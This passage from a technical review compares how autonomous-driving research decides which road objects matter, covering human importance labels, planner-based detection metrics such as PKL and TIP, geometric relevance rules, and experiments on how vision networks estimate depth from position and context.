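Only 703 of the 17,071 objects in Ohn-Bar and Trivedi's breakdown by class, or 4%, have high importance. A detector that missed every one of them could still find 96% of all objects. KITTI's own detection test has a further bias, because even its hardest setting leaves out objects less than 25 pixels high. With the focal length assumed earlier, a car more than 60 m away is below that limit, so missing the wrong-way car at 150 m would not lower the detector's score.

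Ohn-Bar and Trivedi used the ratings to change how a detector learns. In *cost-sensitive training*, some errors add more than others to the total that training tries to reduce, and here the ratings determine which. For example, each highly important object would need a weight of about 23 for these objects to have as much influence as all the others together. They report that detectors trained with the ratings made fewer errors on the more important objects. But mistakes in the ratings carry over into training. If annotators underrate distant traffic, errors in detecting it will count too little.

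### What models learn from the labels

Other researchers train a network to reproduce the labels, and often measure its success by *average precision*. The network ranks the objects by estimated importance, and the precision at each point in the ranking is the share of objects up to that point that are labelled important. Average precision summarises these shares and reaches 100% if every important object ranks above every unimportant one.

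Gao and colleagues follow each detected road user through one second of video. Their network receives the object's appearance, its motion across the image, and the position and size of its box. It also receives the ego vehicle's route as a series of curvatures over about the next 10 m. No planner was running during the recordings, so they reconstructed the route from the path the car then took. The input would therefore already include any swerve around an obstacle. The table gives average precision in percent for different inputs.

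| Input | Left turn | Straight | Right turn | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, motion, box and route | 51.7 | 73.2 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Appearance, motion and box | 42.7 | 71.4 | 48.8 | 69.0 |
| Motion, box and route | 33.1 | 40.4 | 24.2 | 38.2 |
| Single image, no route | 21.8 | 39.8 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| Random scores | 5.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

The route adds 9 to 9.5 points on turns and fewer than two on straight passes, which make up most of the data. One second of history adds 32 points, presumably because a single image rarely shows whether a pedestrian is waiting or stepping out. Errors in detection and tracking would limit even a perfect ranking to 87.3%.

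Appearance adds about as much as history, but this doesn't mean that an object's appearance matters more than its position. The network gets position only as a box in the image, without a distance, and its appearance features also cover the area immediately around the object. So removing these features may also remove some of the evidence about which lane a car is in.

This training method can also deal with the printed car without a separate label for depicted objects. If the detector finds a car on a billboard, annotators are unlikely to have marked it as important, so the network is trained on it as an example of an unimportant object.

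The network scores each road user separately, but the importance of one can depend on another. If a pedestrian steps out between the ego vehicle and the car in front, the car in front matters less for the moment. Zhang, Tawari and colleagues therefore connect the objects in a graph. Before their network scores the objects, it adjusts its description of each one using the descriptions of the others.

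Li and colleagues measured how much such a graph contributes to their own network. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most of the important objects and most of the objects it selects are important. Removing the graph lowered F1 from 66.6% to 60.5%, and removing the intended direction lowered it to 56.4%. The largest drop, from 68.9% to 54.1%, came in a later version of the network when they removed the depth images, which give distance, and the maps that classify each part of the scene. Because they removed the two together, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to position.

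Their main addition is video without importance labels. The network first labels this video itself. It labels an object as important if its score is above 0.8 and as unimportant if below 0.2, and it labels the remaining objects by comparing them with the highest-scoring one among them. Training then continues on both sets of labels, which raised F1 from 68.9% to 72.1% and accuracy from 82.6% to 88.1%.

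The network also has to predict what the ego vehicle is doing and its path over the next two seconds, using the objects it selects as important. If the ego vehicle is waiting at a green light, something is probably in its way, and a network that discarded that object should predict the wait less well. This usefully connects object importance to control, but only loosely, because the network also receives features of the whole image and could find the obstacle there. By comparison, always choosing the object nearest to the ego vehicle gives an F1 of only 28.8%, though this rule is at a disadvantage because it selects one object even when several matter or none does.

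Nan and colleagues combine three kinds of context: the lane markings, a map that distinguishes the road from other surfaces, and a mask that emphasises part of the image according to the ego vehicle's direction. With all three, average precision on TOI is 60%. It falls to 52% without the lane markings, 49% without the mask and 35% without the surface map. With none of them, it is 20%.

Lane markings help only if the network can ignore them for some objects. When Nan's group applied lane information equally to all objects, average precision was 46%, lower than with no lane information. They attribute this to objects such as parked cars, which have little to do with the lanes. The 60% result depends on a component that learns when to switch the lane information off. They also say that one reason drivers consider an oncoming car unimportant is that a lane marking separates it from the ego vehicle.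 That would explain why the car on the opposite carriageway is unimportant, while the wrong-way car would still be important because no marking separates it from the ego vehicle.

The direction mask is harder to interpret. When the ego vehicle turns left, the mask emphasises the right side of the image, because an earlier study found that drivers pay more attention to that side. But in Rank2Tell, most labelled objects on the left have high importance during a left turn. The recordings may differ, or the mask may help for a reason unrelated to the route.

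Progress from one model to the next is also less clear than the original papers suggest. On Rank2Tell, F1 for important objects is 55.8% for Gao and colleagues' method, 56.4% for that of Zhang, Tawari and colleagues, and 64.0% for that of Li and colleagues. On TOI, the order is different: average precision is 50% for Gao and colleagues' method, 23% for that of Li and colleagues, and 16% for that of Zhang, Tawari and colleagues. The latter two methods classified every object as unimportant, which was correct for 91% of objects.

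Sachdeva and colleagues added laser scanner data and reached an F1 of 78.4% on Rank2Tell. When their network also had to distinguish levels of importance, F1 was 58.8% for high, 28.9% for medium and 20.5% for low. It did worst on the levels where the annotators disagreed most, and a larger network would not necessarily improve those scores.

### Asking vision-language models

Models that take images and text can describe the important objects in words. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests this with CODA-LM, a set of 9,768 real scenes containing unusual objects. A model must describe the objects that affect the ego vehicle's driving and explain why. In two further tasks, it explains a single object inside a red box and gives driving advice. GPT-4, working only from text, compares the answers with reference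 answers and deducts points for objects that the reference does not mention. Human annotators then check its scores.

On the first task, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 57.5 out of 100, CODA-VLM, which Chen and colleagues trained on their own data, scored 55.0, and the best of the other open models scored 41.1. CODA-VLM did much better on the boxed objects, scoring 77.7 to GPT-4V's 56.3. GPT-4V probably had an advantage, because it wrote the first draft of the reference answers, which people then corrected. With a plain-text prompt, it had mostly described conspicuous objects and missed minor obstacles, so Chen's group made it go through seven categories of object in turn.

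These results are for models from 2024 or earlier and are no guide to what current models can do. The test also covers only the written answer. A model could name the wrong-way car and explain the danger correctly, but a driving system built on that model could still steer straight towards the car.

The same gap affects the networks trained on importance labels. They reproduce what people think should matter, and none of the scores above involves a planner choosing a path. Gao and colleagues report that importance estimates improve predictions of braking, which supports the labels as a description of human driving but is not evidence about what any driving model uses.

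### Comparing the labels with a planner

Gupta and colleagues add a planner to the comparison. Their method scores each vehicle in two ways, rescales both scores to between 0 and 1, and keeps the higher one. For the first score, they delete the vehicle's points from the laser scan and have LAV, a learned driving model, plan again. The score is the sum of the squared distances between the old and new plans at 20 points along the path.

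The second score is based on what the vehicle might do next. It uses altered versions of the vehicle's predicted path, in which the vehicle stops suddenly, speeds up or cuts across into an adjacent lane. It also applies the same changes to the ego vehicle's path, in case the ego vehicle has to make an emergency manoeuvre. If the two paths come too close, the vehicle gets a score, which is higher the sooner this happens. LAV does not replan in response to these changes, so the score measures possible collisions, not the planner's reactions.

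| Way of ranking objects in HOIST | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Both scores | 71.0% |
| Changed motion alone | 62.1% |
| Removal alone | 46.6% |
| Distance from the ego vehicle | 63.0% |
| Attention weights of the planner PlanT | 57.2% |
| All objects equal | 15.9% |

Attention weights are numbers inside PlanT that set how strongly it draws on each object. PlanT plans only four points ahead, and Gupta's group found that it usually gave high weights only to the few nearest objects. Ranking objects by distance alone matched the human labels better than ranking them by attention weight. The full method also ranks pedestrians by distance alone, which matches the labels almost perfectly, although HOIST has only 45 important pedestrians. For vehicles, the full method scores 68.8% and ranking by distance scores 61.4%.

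Removal alone matches the labels less well than distance does, partly because of the question the annotators answered. A car keeping its place in the next lane is something to watch, but deleting it should barely change the plan. The simulated lane change identifies such vehicles, and the full method drops to 56.5% without this simulation.

Planner errors also contribute to the mismatch between removal scores and human labels. In one scene, deleting a truck made LAV plan to slow down, which gave the truck an undeserved removal score. A mismatch can therefore come from a faulty planner or from a sound planner that has no reason to react yet. If the annotators had separately marked the vehicles that called for an immediate change in driving, ignoring one of them would clearly be a planner error.

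## Relevance calculated from geometry or from a planner

Human labels take a lot of work to collect, so several research groups calculate relevance instead, either from the positions and speeds of vehicles or from the behaviour of a planner. Most of them want to improve the scores used to rank detectors.

nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, has a typical score. A detection is correct if its centre lies close enough to the centre of a real object, with limits from 0.5 to 4 m, and a real object without such a detection is a miss. Average precision, here with detections ranked by the detector's confidence, then counts every object of a class equally. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that missing a distant parked car therefore costs a detector as much as missing a car that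 brakes hard just in front of it. A false car directly ahead also costs about as much as one 30 m behind. In the motorway scene, a detector would lose no more for missing the wrong-way car than for missing the car on the opposite carriageway.

### Which objects could reach the ego vehicle

Mori and colleagues take one object at a time and ignore all other traffic, since other traffic could only restrict what that object can do. Along the line between the object and the ego vehicle, they check whether each is moving towards the other or away. For each combination they derive a requirement from German traffic law:

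- If the ego vehicle is following the object, it must be able to stop without a collision even if the object brakes suddenly.
- If the object is following the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle must not force it to brake without good reason.
- If the two are approaching each other, the ego vehicle must come to a standstill before the other vehicle reaches it.
- If they are moving apart, the ego vehicle must meet the same standstill requirement, because the other vehicle could reverse its direction.

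Another test covers moving into a lane in front of another vehicle. An object is relevant if the worst case violates any of these requirements.

Both oncoming cars in the motorway scene fall under the standstill requirement. In the worst case, the ego vehicle accelerates at a during its reaction time t and then brakes at b. From a speed v₁, it covers the distance

s₁ = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b

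and comes to a standstill after the time

T = t + (v₁ + at) / b

The other car, which starts at speed v₂, accelerates towards it the whole time and covers

s₂ = v₂T + ½aT²

The oncoming car is relevant if the gap, minus the sizes of the two vehicles, is no more than s₁ + s₂. With the values used earlier (1.5 s, 10 m/s² and 7 m/s²) and both cars at 30 m/s, s₁ is 201 m, T is 7.9 s and s₂ is 552 m, so an oncoming car is relevant up to about 750 m away. To cover 552 m in 7.9 s, it would have to reach 109 m/s, or nearly 400 km/h. Mori and colleagues allow this because they limit the other car only by the grip of its tyres. Milder assumptions about the two drivers give much shorter distances.

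| Assumption | Distance at which an oncoming car becomes relevant |
|---|---|
| Both drivers react after 1.5 s and brake at 7 m/s² | 219 m |
| Time to collision is below 4 s | 240 m |
| The ego vehicle reacts and brakes, the other car keeps its speed | 283 m |
| Worst case of Mori and colleagues | about 750 m |

The third row probably fits a driver who hasn't noticed being on the wrong carriageway.

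Mori and colleagues applied their method to 348,000 bounding boxes from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording covers only about 420 m of road, so the maximum of 400 m given earlier may reflect the length of road recorded more than the distance at which objects stop being relevant. At motorway speeds, the method would exclude few of the oncoming vehicles on a stretch this short, and it can't show which of the rest matter most.

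The nearest-object rule in *Safe Perception* is narrower, since it requires only one detection per lane. Buerkle and colleagues at Intel Labs check it while the vehicle drives, using a second system that takes laser scanner data and doesn't need to recognise object classes. This system treats laser points as an obstacle if they are clearly above the road surface but too low for the vehicle to pass underneath. Its trained networks can add doubtful points but not remove clear ones. They report that the system misses fewer than 0.2% of obstacles, with a false alarm rate below 2%. Such a system would register the billboard as a solid object beside the road but couldn't mistake the printed car for a vehicle.

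The nearest-object rule assumes that anything farther away in the same lane can affect the ego vehicle only through the nearest object. This assumption fails if the leading car swerves to avoid a wrong-way car ahead of it. The ego vehicle then has less time to react than if it had tracked both cars from the start. Buerkle and colleagues leave hidden objects to other methods, but a tall vehicle or a bend can make the second car visible well before the first one moves.

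It is hard to check whether a geometric rule excludes the right objects. *SURE-Val* (2023), which extends relevance criteria to towns, does this with a model that predicts human driving. If the excluded objects are irrelevant, deleting them from the model's input should not make its predictions worse. The test detected rules designed to exclude relevant objects, and its results supported the proposed criteria. However, it measures prediction quality across a large dataset, and wrong-way cars are so rare that a rule could exclude all of them with hardly any effect on the result.

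### Weighting detections by criticality

*Criticality weighting* gives each object a number between 0 and 1, whereas a list of relevant objects treats a car 10 m away and one 400 m away alike. In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi combine three scores into this number, for the object's distance, whether it is on a possible collision course, and the time to collision. Each score falls to zero beyond a threshold that the user chooses. The plausibility formula of Guo and colleagues uses similar quantities. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) also considers using such measures to separate relevant from non-relevant objects when judging a detector's safety.

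The weights then replace the simple counts in the detection score. Suppose a scene contains an oncoming car with a criticality of 0.9 and a parked car with 0.1. A detector that finds only the parked car finds half the objects but only 10% of the total criticality.

The thresholds largely determine the result. Ceccarelli and Montecchi report that five of six detectors got their best weighted score with a distance threshold of 25 m and a time threshold of 4 s. With these thresholds, both cars in the ego lane would get no weight for distance, because they are 150 m away. The wrong-way car would still get some weight for its time to collision of 2.5 s, while the leading car, at 30 s, would get none. But a high score is a poor reason to choose a threshold, because nearby objects are easier to detect, so a short threshold makes the detector look better than it is.

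### Comparing the plans

Philion and colleagues avoid choosing weights by hand. They give a trained planner the true objects, then the detected ones, and measure how much its plan changes. The planner divides the area around the ego vehicle into squares of 0.3 m and gives each square a probability that the vehicle will be there at a certain time. Their score, the planning KL-divergence or PKL, is

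PKL = Σ D( p(x | o\*) ‖ p(x | o) )

Here o\* stands for the true objects over the last two seconds, o for the detected ones, and p(x | o) for the planner's probabilities for the ego vehicle's position x. The sum runs over 16 moments in the next four seconds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P / Q)

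It is zero if the two are identical. As a simplified example, suppose the planner chooses only between slowing down and holding its speed, and gives slowing down a probability of 90% when it has the true objects. If a detector misses a car braking ahead and this probability falls to 10%, the divergence is 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car and the probability falls to 88%, the divergence is 0.002, so the first miss scores almost 900 times as high as the second.

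In their main experiment, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from real nuScenes scenes, choosing them by distance or by speed. The official nuScenes score stayed roughly the same whichever vehicles they deleted. PKL rose when the missing vehicles were closer or faster, although nobody had programmed it to do so. They also deleted objects one at a time to measure the relevance of each, and the most important object was not always the nearest.

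They then showed people pairs of faulty detections for the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, people agreed with PKL rather than the nuScenes score. The two scores disagreed on every pair shown, so PKL's advantage would be smaller on ordinary scenes. Some participants' comments also suggest that they misunderstood the task.

The planner's input extends only 60 m ahead, so in the motorway scene it receives no information about a car at 150 m. Failing to detect the wrong-way car would add zero to PKL until the car came within 60 m, one second before impact. A 60 m range may be adequate for the city streets in nuScenes, but a low PKL there doesn't show that a detector is good enough for a motorway.

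Ceccarelli and Montecchi's experiments show how far PKL can differ from an ordinary score. They ran six detectors on ten nuScenes scenes and tried to improve the plans by filtering the detections. Their filter required less certainty for detections with high criticality than for those with low criticality. The table shows results for three of the detectors, where lower PKL is better.

| Detector | Average precision | Mean PKL | Mean PKL with filter |
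|---|---|---|---|
| SSN (laser) | 0.46 | 3.49 | 3.25 |
| RegNet (laser) | 0.45 | 78.95 | 42.56 |
| FCOS3D (camera) | 0.32 | 4.10 | 3.97 |

SSN and RegNet have nearly the same average precision, but RegNet's PKL is more than 20 times as high. FCOS3D correctly detects far fewer objects than RegNet but still leads to much better plans. The gains from filtering are less certain, because Ceccarelli and Montecchi chose the best of many settings on the same ten scenes they report. They also cite earlier work in which PKL could not distinguish between safe and hazardous departures from the reference plan.

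### Measuring sensitivity instead of a finished plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) argue in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* that a detector's poor PKL may be due to the planner, and that most real vehicles don't use neural planners like the one behind PKL. They replace the planner with a cost function, a formula that gives each possible movement a penalty. For nuScenes, the penalty is a weighted sum of six terms covering distance from the lane centre, heading relative to the lane, distance from the goal, steering and acceleration, and closeness to other road users now and in the next three seconds. They fit the weights to 128 scenes of human driving so that the paths with the lowest penalty resemble the recorded ones.

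The relevance of an object is then the gradient of the cost, meaning how quickly the penalty changes as the object's position shifts. In a simulated head-on encounter, Ivanovic and Pavone compare two wrong predictions of the other vehicle's path with equal displacement errors. One veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a gradient of 0.90, and the other veers away and has a gradient of 0.21. The true path has a gradient of 0.57. They increase the error of any prediction whose gradient exceeds that of the true path, so only the first prediction gets a penalty. (They report that this makes its error 25% higher than the other's, but their formula gives 33%.)

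For detection, the rule requires a position to be more accurate where the gradient is large. Megvii, an open-source detector, scored worse under this rule, so at least some of its errors concern objects that influence the plan. However, the rule can never raise a score, so the drop means little without a comparison with other detectors.

Calculating relevance from a cost function avoids the faults of a particular planner but introduces others. The gradient measures the effect of a small shift, which isn't the same as the danger. The closeness terms are bell curves that peak where the two vehicles would occupy the same place, and the gradient at the peak is zero, so a predicted direct hit could have a lower relevance than a near miss. The formula also has no term for class, so a pedestrian and a truck at the same distance count alike.

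### Counting what an error costs

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object to any score based only on how much the plan changes. If a detector reports a traffic cone that isn't there, the vehicle may take a long detour, which is a large change that does little harm. If the detector puts a real cone slightly out of place, the vehicle may barely change course and hit it.

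The TIP score uses the values that a planner gives to its options. Suppose driving on is worth 0 if the road is clear and −10 if the vehicle would hit something, and hard braking is always worth −5. On a clear road, driving on scores 5 points more than braking. If the detector wrongly reports an obstacle in the lane, driving on scores 5 points less, so the error shifts the difference by 10 points. TIP calculates this shift between the best action and each alternative, and takes the worst one. It can therefore register an error that doesn't change the plan but brings the vehicle close to a wrong decision.

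In one example, a vehicle travels at 14 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that its detector misses. The vehicle can brake at no more than 4 m/s² and needs about 30 m to stop. PKL is higher for closer obstacles. TIP is worst for an obstacle at 30 m, because the vehicle would hit one at 20 or 25 m even if the detector had worked. A second vehicle that brakes harder and stops in about 20 m could have avoided the obstacle at 25 m, so the same miss has different consequences for the two vehicles.

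This reasoning is right about which collisions are avoidable, but it leaves out their severity. Even 15 m of braking at 4 m/s² would cut the first vehicle's impact speed from 14 to about 9 m/s. A planner that gives every collision the same value would assign no value to that reduction. The same objection applies to braking for the wrong-way car.

Li and Yang asked ten drivers to judge pairs of scenes on which the scores disagreed. The drivers sided with TIP over PKL in 61% of cases and over the nuScenes score in 82%. Li and Yang also warn that scores from different planners are not comparable and that the planner needs thorough testing first.

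### Adding one object to an empty road

The methods so far are mostly used to evaluate detectors. In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) use a planner to measure each object's relevance directly, then train a second model to estimate it quickly. They call the method self-supervised because the planner supplies all the training labels.

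Their starting point is a weakness of counterfactual removal. For example, an ego vehicle is waiting to turn left at a T-junction because it has to give way to two approaching cars. If the researcher deletes either car, the ego vehicle still waits for the other. Neither deletion changes the plan, so by this test both cars are irrelevant, even though they are the only reason the ego vehicle is waiting.

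Lusvarghi and colleagues therefore begin with an empty road and add one object at a time. On the empty road the ego vehicle turns at once. With either car present it waits, so both count as relevant. They measure relevance by the displacement error between the two plans:

ADE = (1/N) Σ ‖x_empty − x_object‖

The sum runs over the N points of the plan, which here are 0.1 s apart and cover five seconds. The term x_empty is the ego vehicle's planned position on the empty road, and x_object is its planned position at the same moment with the object present. An object with any value above zero counts as relevant.

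They tested the method with the Autoware driving system and simulated traffic at a T-junction without traffic lights. In one case, the ego vehicle drives straight on at 50 km/h when a car from the side road turns across its path. The ego vehicle plans to slow down, and the displacement is 6.1 m, about what steady braking at 1.5 m/s² would produce. In the other case, the car stops before the junction and gives way. The two plans are identical, and the displacement is 0 m.

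Lusvarghi and colleagues note that the human labels collected by Gupta and colleagues mark such a waiting car as important, and they consider their own result more accurate. But the planner received the path that every object would actually take over the next ten seconds of the simulation, including the car's stop. No driver has this information, so a driver has to allow for the possibility that the approaching car won't stop. The annotators were also marking vehicles to watch, and this car is one of them.

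Adding objects to an empty road also has a weakness, which mirrors the one in removal: it misses objects that matter only when others are present. Suppose a broken-down car blocks the ego lane on a two-way road while another car approaches in the oncoming lane. The ego vehicle must wait for the approaching car before pulling out, so removing that car from the full scene reveals its effect. Adding it to an empty road gives a relevance of zero, because the ego vehicle stays in its lane. The results differ because insertion tests whether an object is enough to change the plan on its own, while removal tests whether the plan depends on the object given everything else in the scene.

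Testing every combination of objects would cover both situations but is impractical. Thirty objects have over a billion combinations, and Autoware takes 160 ms to produce a plan, so testing them all would take more than five years. Testing the 30 objects singly and in all 435 pairs would take a little over a minute, which is feasible for analysing recordings. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave the influence of objects on each other to future work.

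Displacement is also an imperfect measure of importance because it depends on speed. A vehicle moving at a steady 5 km/h covers about 7 m in five seconds, so even stopping instantly changes its average position over that time by only 3.5 m. By this measure, a pedestrian directly in front of it would matter less than the turning car that made the ego vehicle slow gently from 50 km/h.

### A model that predicts relevance

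Calculating a new plan for each of 30 objects would take Autoware almost five seconds, which is too slow while driving. Lusvarghi and colleagues therefore trained a model on the results from 10,000 simulated traffic situations. The model combines many small decision trees and uses the states of the ego vehicle and the object, including the object's future path, to estimate the displacement. It takes 0.9 ms per object.

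On situations held back from training, the model's root-mean-square error was 0.5 m, and it accounted for 79% of the variation in displacement. Always guessing the average would roughly double the error, to about 1.1 m. The model is less suited to deciding whether an object is relevant at all, since that depends on distinguishing zero from a small displacement. All the situations come from the same junction and contain only vehicles, so the results don't show whether the model would work elsewhere.

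Lusvarghi and colleagues use the model to map where a relevant object could be. The relevant areas are the same at 20 km/h and 50 km/h, but the displacements are larger at 50 km/h. Everything behind the ego vehicle has zero relevance, and they suggest that a vehicle could reduce the resolution or frame rate of the sensors covering such areas.

That suggestion is risky because the map reflects one planner on one kind of road. This junction has only one lane in each direction, so the ego vehicle never changes lane. On a motorway, a fast car behind the ego vehicle in the next lane can prevent it from pulling out to overtake, and the geometric method of Mori and colleagues tests for this case. Any fault in the planner would also carry over to the map. If a planner held its course towards a wrong-way car, the displacement would be zero and the model would learn that such cars are irrelevant. A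 vehicle using the map might then monitor them less closely.

A geometric list can expose this kind of fault because it doesn't depend on what the planner does. Because the list is conservative, it is more informative about the objects it leaves out than about those it includes. If the planner brakes for an object that is too far away to affect the ego vehicle even in the worst case, the planner is very probably at fault. Ignoring an object on the list may be correct, as it is with the car on the opposite carriageway, so someone has to check whether a barrier, a traffic rule or the other car's path justifies it.

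## Experiments on how vision models use position and surroundings

The calculations in the previous section mostly start from known object positions. A camera-based model has to estimate those positions, and an error can make a harmless object appear to be in the ego vehicle's path before planning begins. Researchers study such errors by altering images or choosing misleading ones, then checking what a vision model recognises and how far away it places each object. The models don't drive in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether an error would make a vehicle brake or steer.

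### How surroundings enter a network

Many vision models are convolutional networks, in which each layer computes a value for every location in the image from a small neighbourhood in the layer before. The part of the image that can influence a value is its *receptive field*. With three-by-three neighbourhoods, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer and 21 after ten, and it grows much faster if the network lowers the resolution between layers. Values deep in the network therefore describe a location together with its surroundings. Many detectors then combine the values inside a rectangle around each possible object. As Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) explain in *The Elephant in the Room*, the rectangle usually includes some background, and the values inside it also carry information from outside it.

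Transformers mix information across the whole image from the start. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* describes the usual design, in which the network cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector of numbers. Self-attention then lets every token use information from every other token, so a patch of road can immediately affect the token for a distant car. Self-attention does not account for where the patches were in the image, so the network adds a *position embedding* to each token to encode its patch's location.

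Many driving models convert camera features into a *bird's-eye map*, a grid of the scene from above. A pixel gives a direction from the camera but no distance, so the model has to estimate the distance to choose a grid cell. The scale also varies across the image. In an example from *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), two equal squares of a picture cover 0.32 and 2.94 square units of ground because one shows ground much farther away.

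If the model gets an object's distance wrong, the object's estimated position shifts along the line of sight. Suppose the ego vehicle is entering a left-hand bend with a radius of 300 m, and a billboard showing a car stands 100 m straight ahead. The ego lane passes about 17 m to the left of the billboard. If the model estimates the distance as 30 m, it places the printed car 1.5 m from the centre of the ego lane.

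### Estimating distance from height in the image

There are two simple ways to estimate the distance Z of a car from a single image:

Z = f · H / h  (from size)

Z = f · Y / (y − y₀)  (from position)

Here f is the focal length in pixels, H is the car's real height and h is its height in the image. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y − y₀ is how far below the horizon the car touches the ground in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, a car 50 m away touches the ground 30 pixels below the horizon, and a car 150 m away touches it 10 pixels below.

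Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested which of these cues four depth networks use. They cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI images, at simulated distances of up to three times the original. In one set of images, the object became smaller and moved up towards the horizon, as it would if it were really farther away. In another it moved up but kept its size, and in a third it became smaller but stayed in the same place.

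When the car's position and size both changed, three of the networks estimated its distance well and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four estimates still roughly followed the distance. When only the size changed, none of the estimates changed, even for a car shrunk to a third of its original size.

The position cue depends on the angle of the camera, which changes whenever the vehicle pitches. In ordinary KITTI images, the depth maps of the MonoDepth network shifted only about 60% as far as the horizon did, so a 10-pixel shift in the horizon would leave an error of about 4 pixels. With that error, the formula would place a car that is 150 m away at 107 m or 250 m, depending on the direction of the shift. It would place a car that is 50 m away at 44 m or 58 m.

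MonoDepth also has trouble detecting unfamiliar objects. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, the depth map showed flat road there, but adding a dark shadow underneath made both appear. Nearly all cars in KITTI have such a shadow. When simple artificial shapes had a black lower edge at least 13 pixels thick, MonoDepth's distance estimate was within 10% of its estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not have this effect.

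*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats these tests with DPT, a transformer. DPT relies less than MonoDepth on the point where an object meets the ground, uses size to some extent, and detects the fridge without a shadow. But DPT was also trained on more varied images, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the transformer design.

### What this implies for a printed car

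The following is an inference from the position formula, since Van Dijk and de Croon did not test pictures of cars. Suppose a billboard stands 50 m away on a flat road, with the camera as before.

| Height of the printed wheels above the road | Position in the image | Distance from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 30 pixels below the horizon | 50 m |
| 0.5 m | 20 pixels below | 75 m |
| 1 m | 10 pixels below | 150 m |
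| 1.5 m | on the horizon | infinite |
| 3 m | 30 pixels above | none |

A model that followed the formula exactly would place a raised picture of a car too far away, and it would find no valid distance for a car on a billboard above the horizon. A car pictured on a poster near the ground or low on the side of a bus is more likely to pass for a real car on the road. But training images rarely contain cars above the horizon, so it is hard to predict what a real network would do with one.

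The car's size in the image could reveal the mistake. A printed car 3 m high at 50 m is 60 pixels high in the image, the same as a real car 1.5 m high at 25 m. If the printed car's wheels are 1 m above the road, its size indicates a distance of 25 m and its position indicates 150 m. No ordinary car standing on a flat road could produce both values, but a network that ignores size cannot detect the conflict.

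The position formula gives the right distance for the wrong-way car, as it does for any car on a flat road. Telling which lane the car is in is harder, because at 150 m a sideways difference of 3.5 m is only 23 pixels. Van Dijk and de Croon deliberately pasted cars where the scene would remain plausible, so their tests provide little evidence about this case.

### Changing the surroundings

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested how much a model relies on surroundings. They deleted one object from a photograph, filled the gap with plausible background and ran the model again. They tested UperNet, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or sidewalk. Deleting a car noticeably changed UperNet's accuracy on the road in 21% of cases and on the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, UperNet labelled part of the road as sidewalk once the car was gone.

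The filled-in background could have caused some of these errors, but unedited photographs show a similar pattern. The scores below measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The retrained version learned from photographs with objects deleted.

| Region | Photographs | UperNet | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | with cars | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Road | without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 |
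| Sidewalk | with cars | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Sidewalk | without cars | 0.40 | 0.46 |

UperNet's reliance on cars probably explains part of the gap, because retraining improved the scores on photographs without cars. These photographs may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual road surfaces.

Shetty and colleagues also tested a classifier that scores an image for the presence of each kind of object. In 34% of cases, it gave a higher score to an image without the object than to one that contained the object but lacked something else. For example, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with the keyboard deleted and the monitors kept, but 1.99 with the monitors deleted and the keyboard kept. Ordinary tests miss this problem because keyboards and monitors usually appear together. The classifier's average precision for computer mice was 88%, yet it made this kind of error in over 90% of the images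 with a mouse.

Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. In some positions a leading detector missed the elephant, and in one it labeled the elephant a chair. The detector also stopped detecting some other objects and changed the labels of others, including some that the elephant did not touch.

They then measured this effect on 29 images. They pasted an object at positions 5 pixels apart and compared the detections of the original objects with those in the unaltered image. At 20.6% of positions, the average overlap between the old and new boxes fell below one half. Most of these drops came from the pasted object covering others. When it covered none, the figure was 4.5%.

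In another example from Rosenfeld's group, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box made no difference, but blacking out the background inside the box as well changed the label to "cat". When the group then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". The cat's own pixels were the same throughout, which suggests that the surroundings interfered. Pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges, which may cause some of these errors. The percentages are from 2018 and can't be assumed to hold for current detectors.

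Surroundings can still be useful evidence. At 150 m, the wrong-way car is little more than a dark blob, and a blob is more likely to be a car if it is on a road. Shetty and colleagues found a similar dependence between plants and pots, which is reasonable because a pot without its plant looks much like a bin. But surroundings can also mislead. Cars on a motorway rarely face the wrong way in their lane, so a model that relied heavily on context might detect the wrong-way car but give it the usual heading for that lane. This error would make it look like an ordinary leading car, though neither experiment tested for it.

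### Tests of recent models

Newer models still use height in the image as a sign of distance. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven models which of two objects was closer. Height misled eight of them more than size did. On real photographs, one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right in 89.2% of cases when height and size both agreed with the true depth and in 75.0% when height was misleading. On rendered scenes with stronger conflicts, its accuracy fell from 94.4% to 42.8%.

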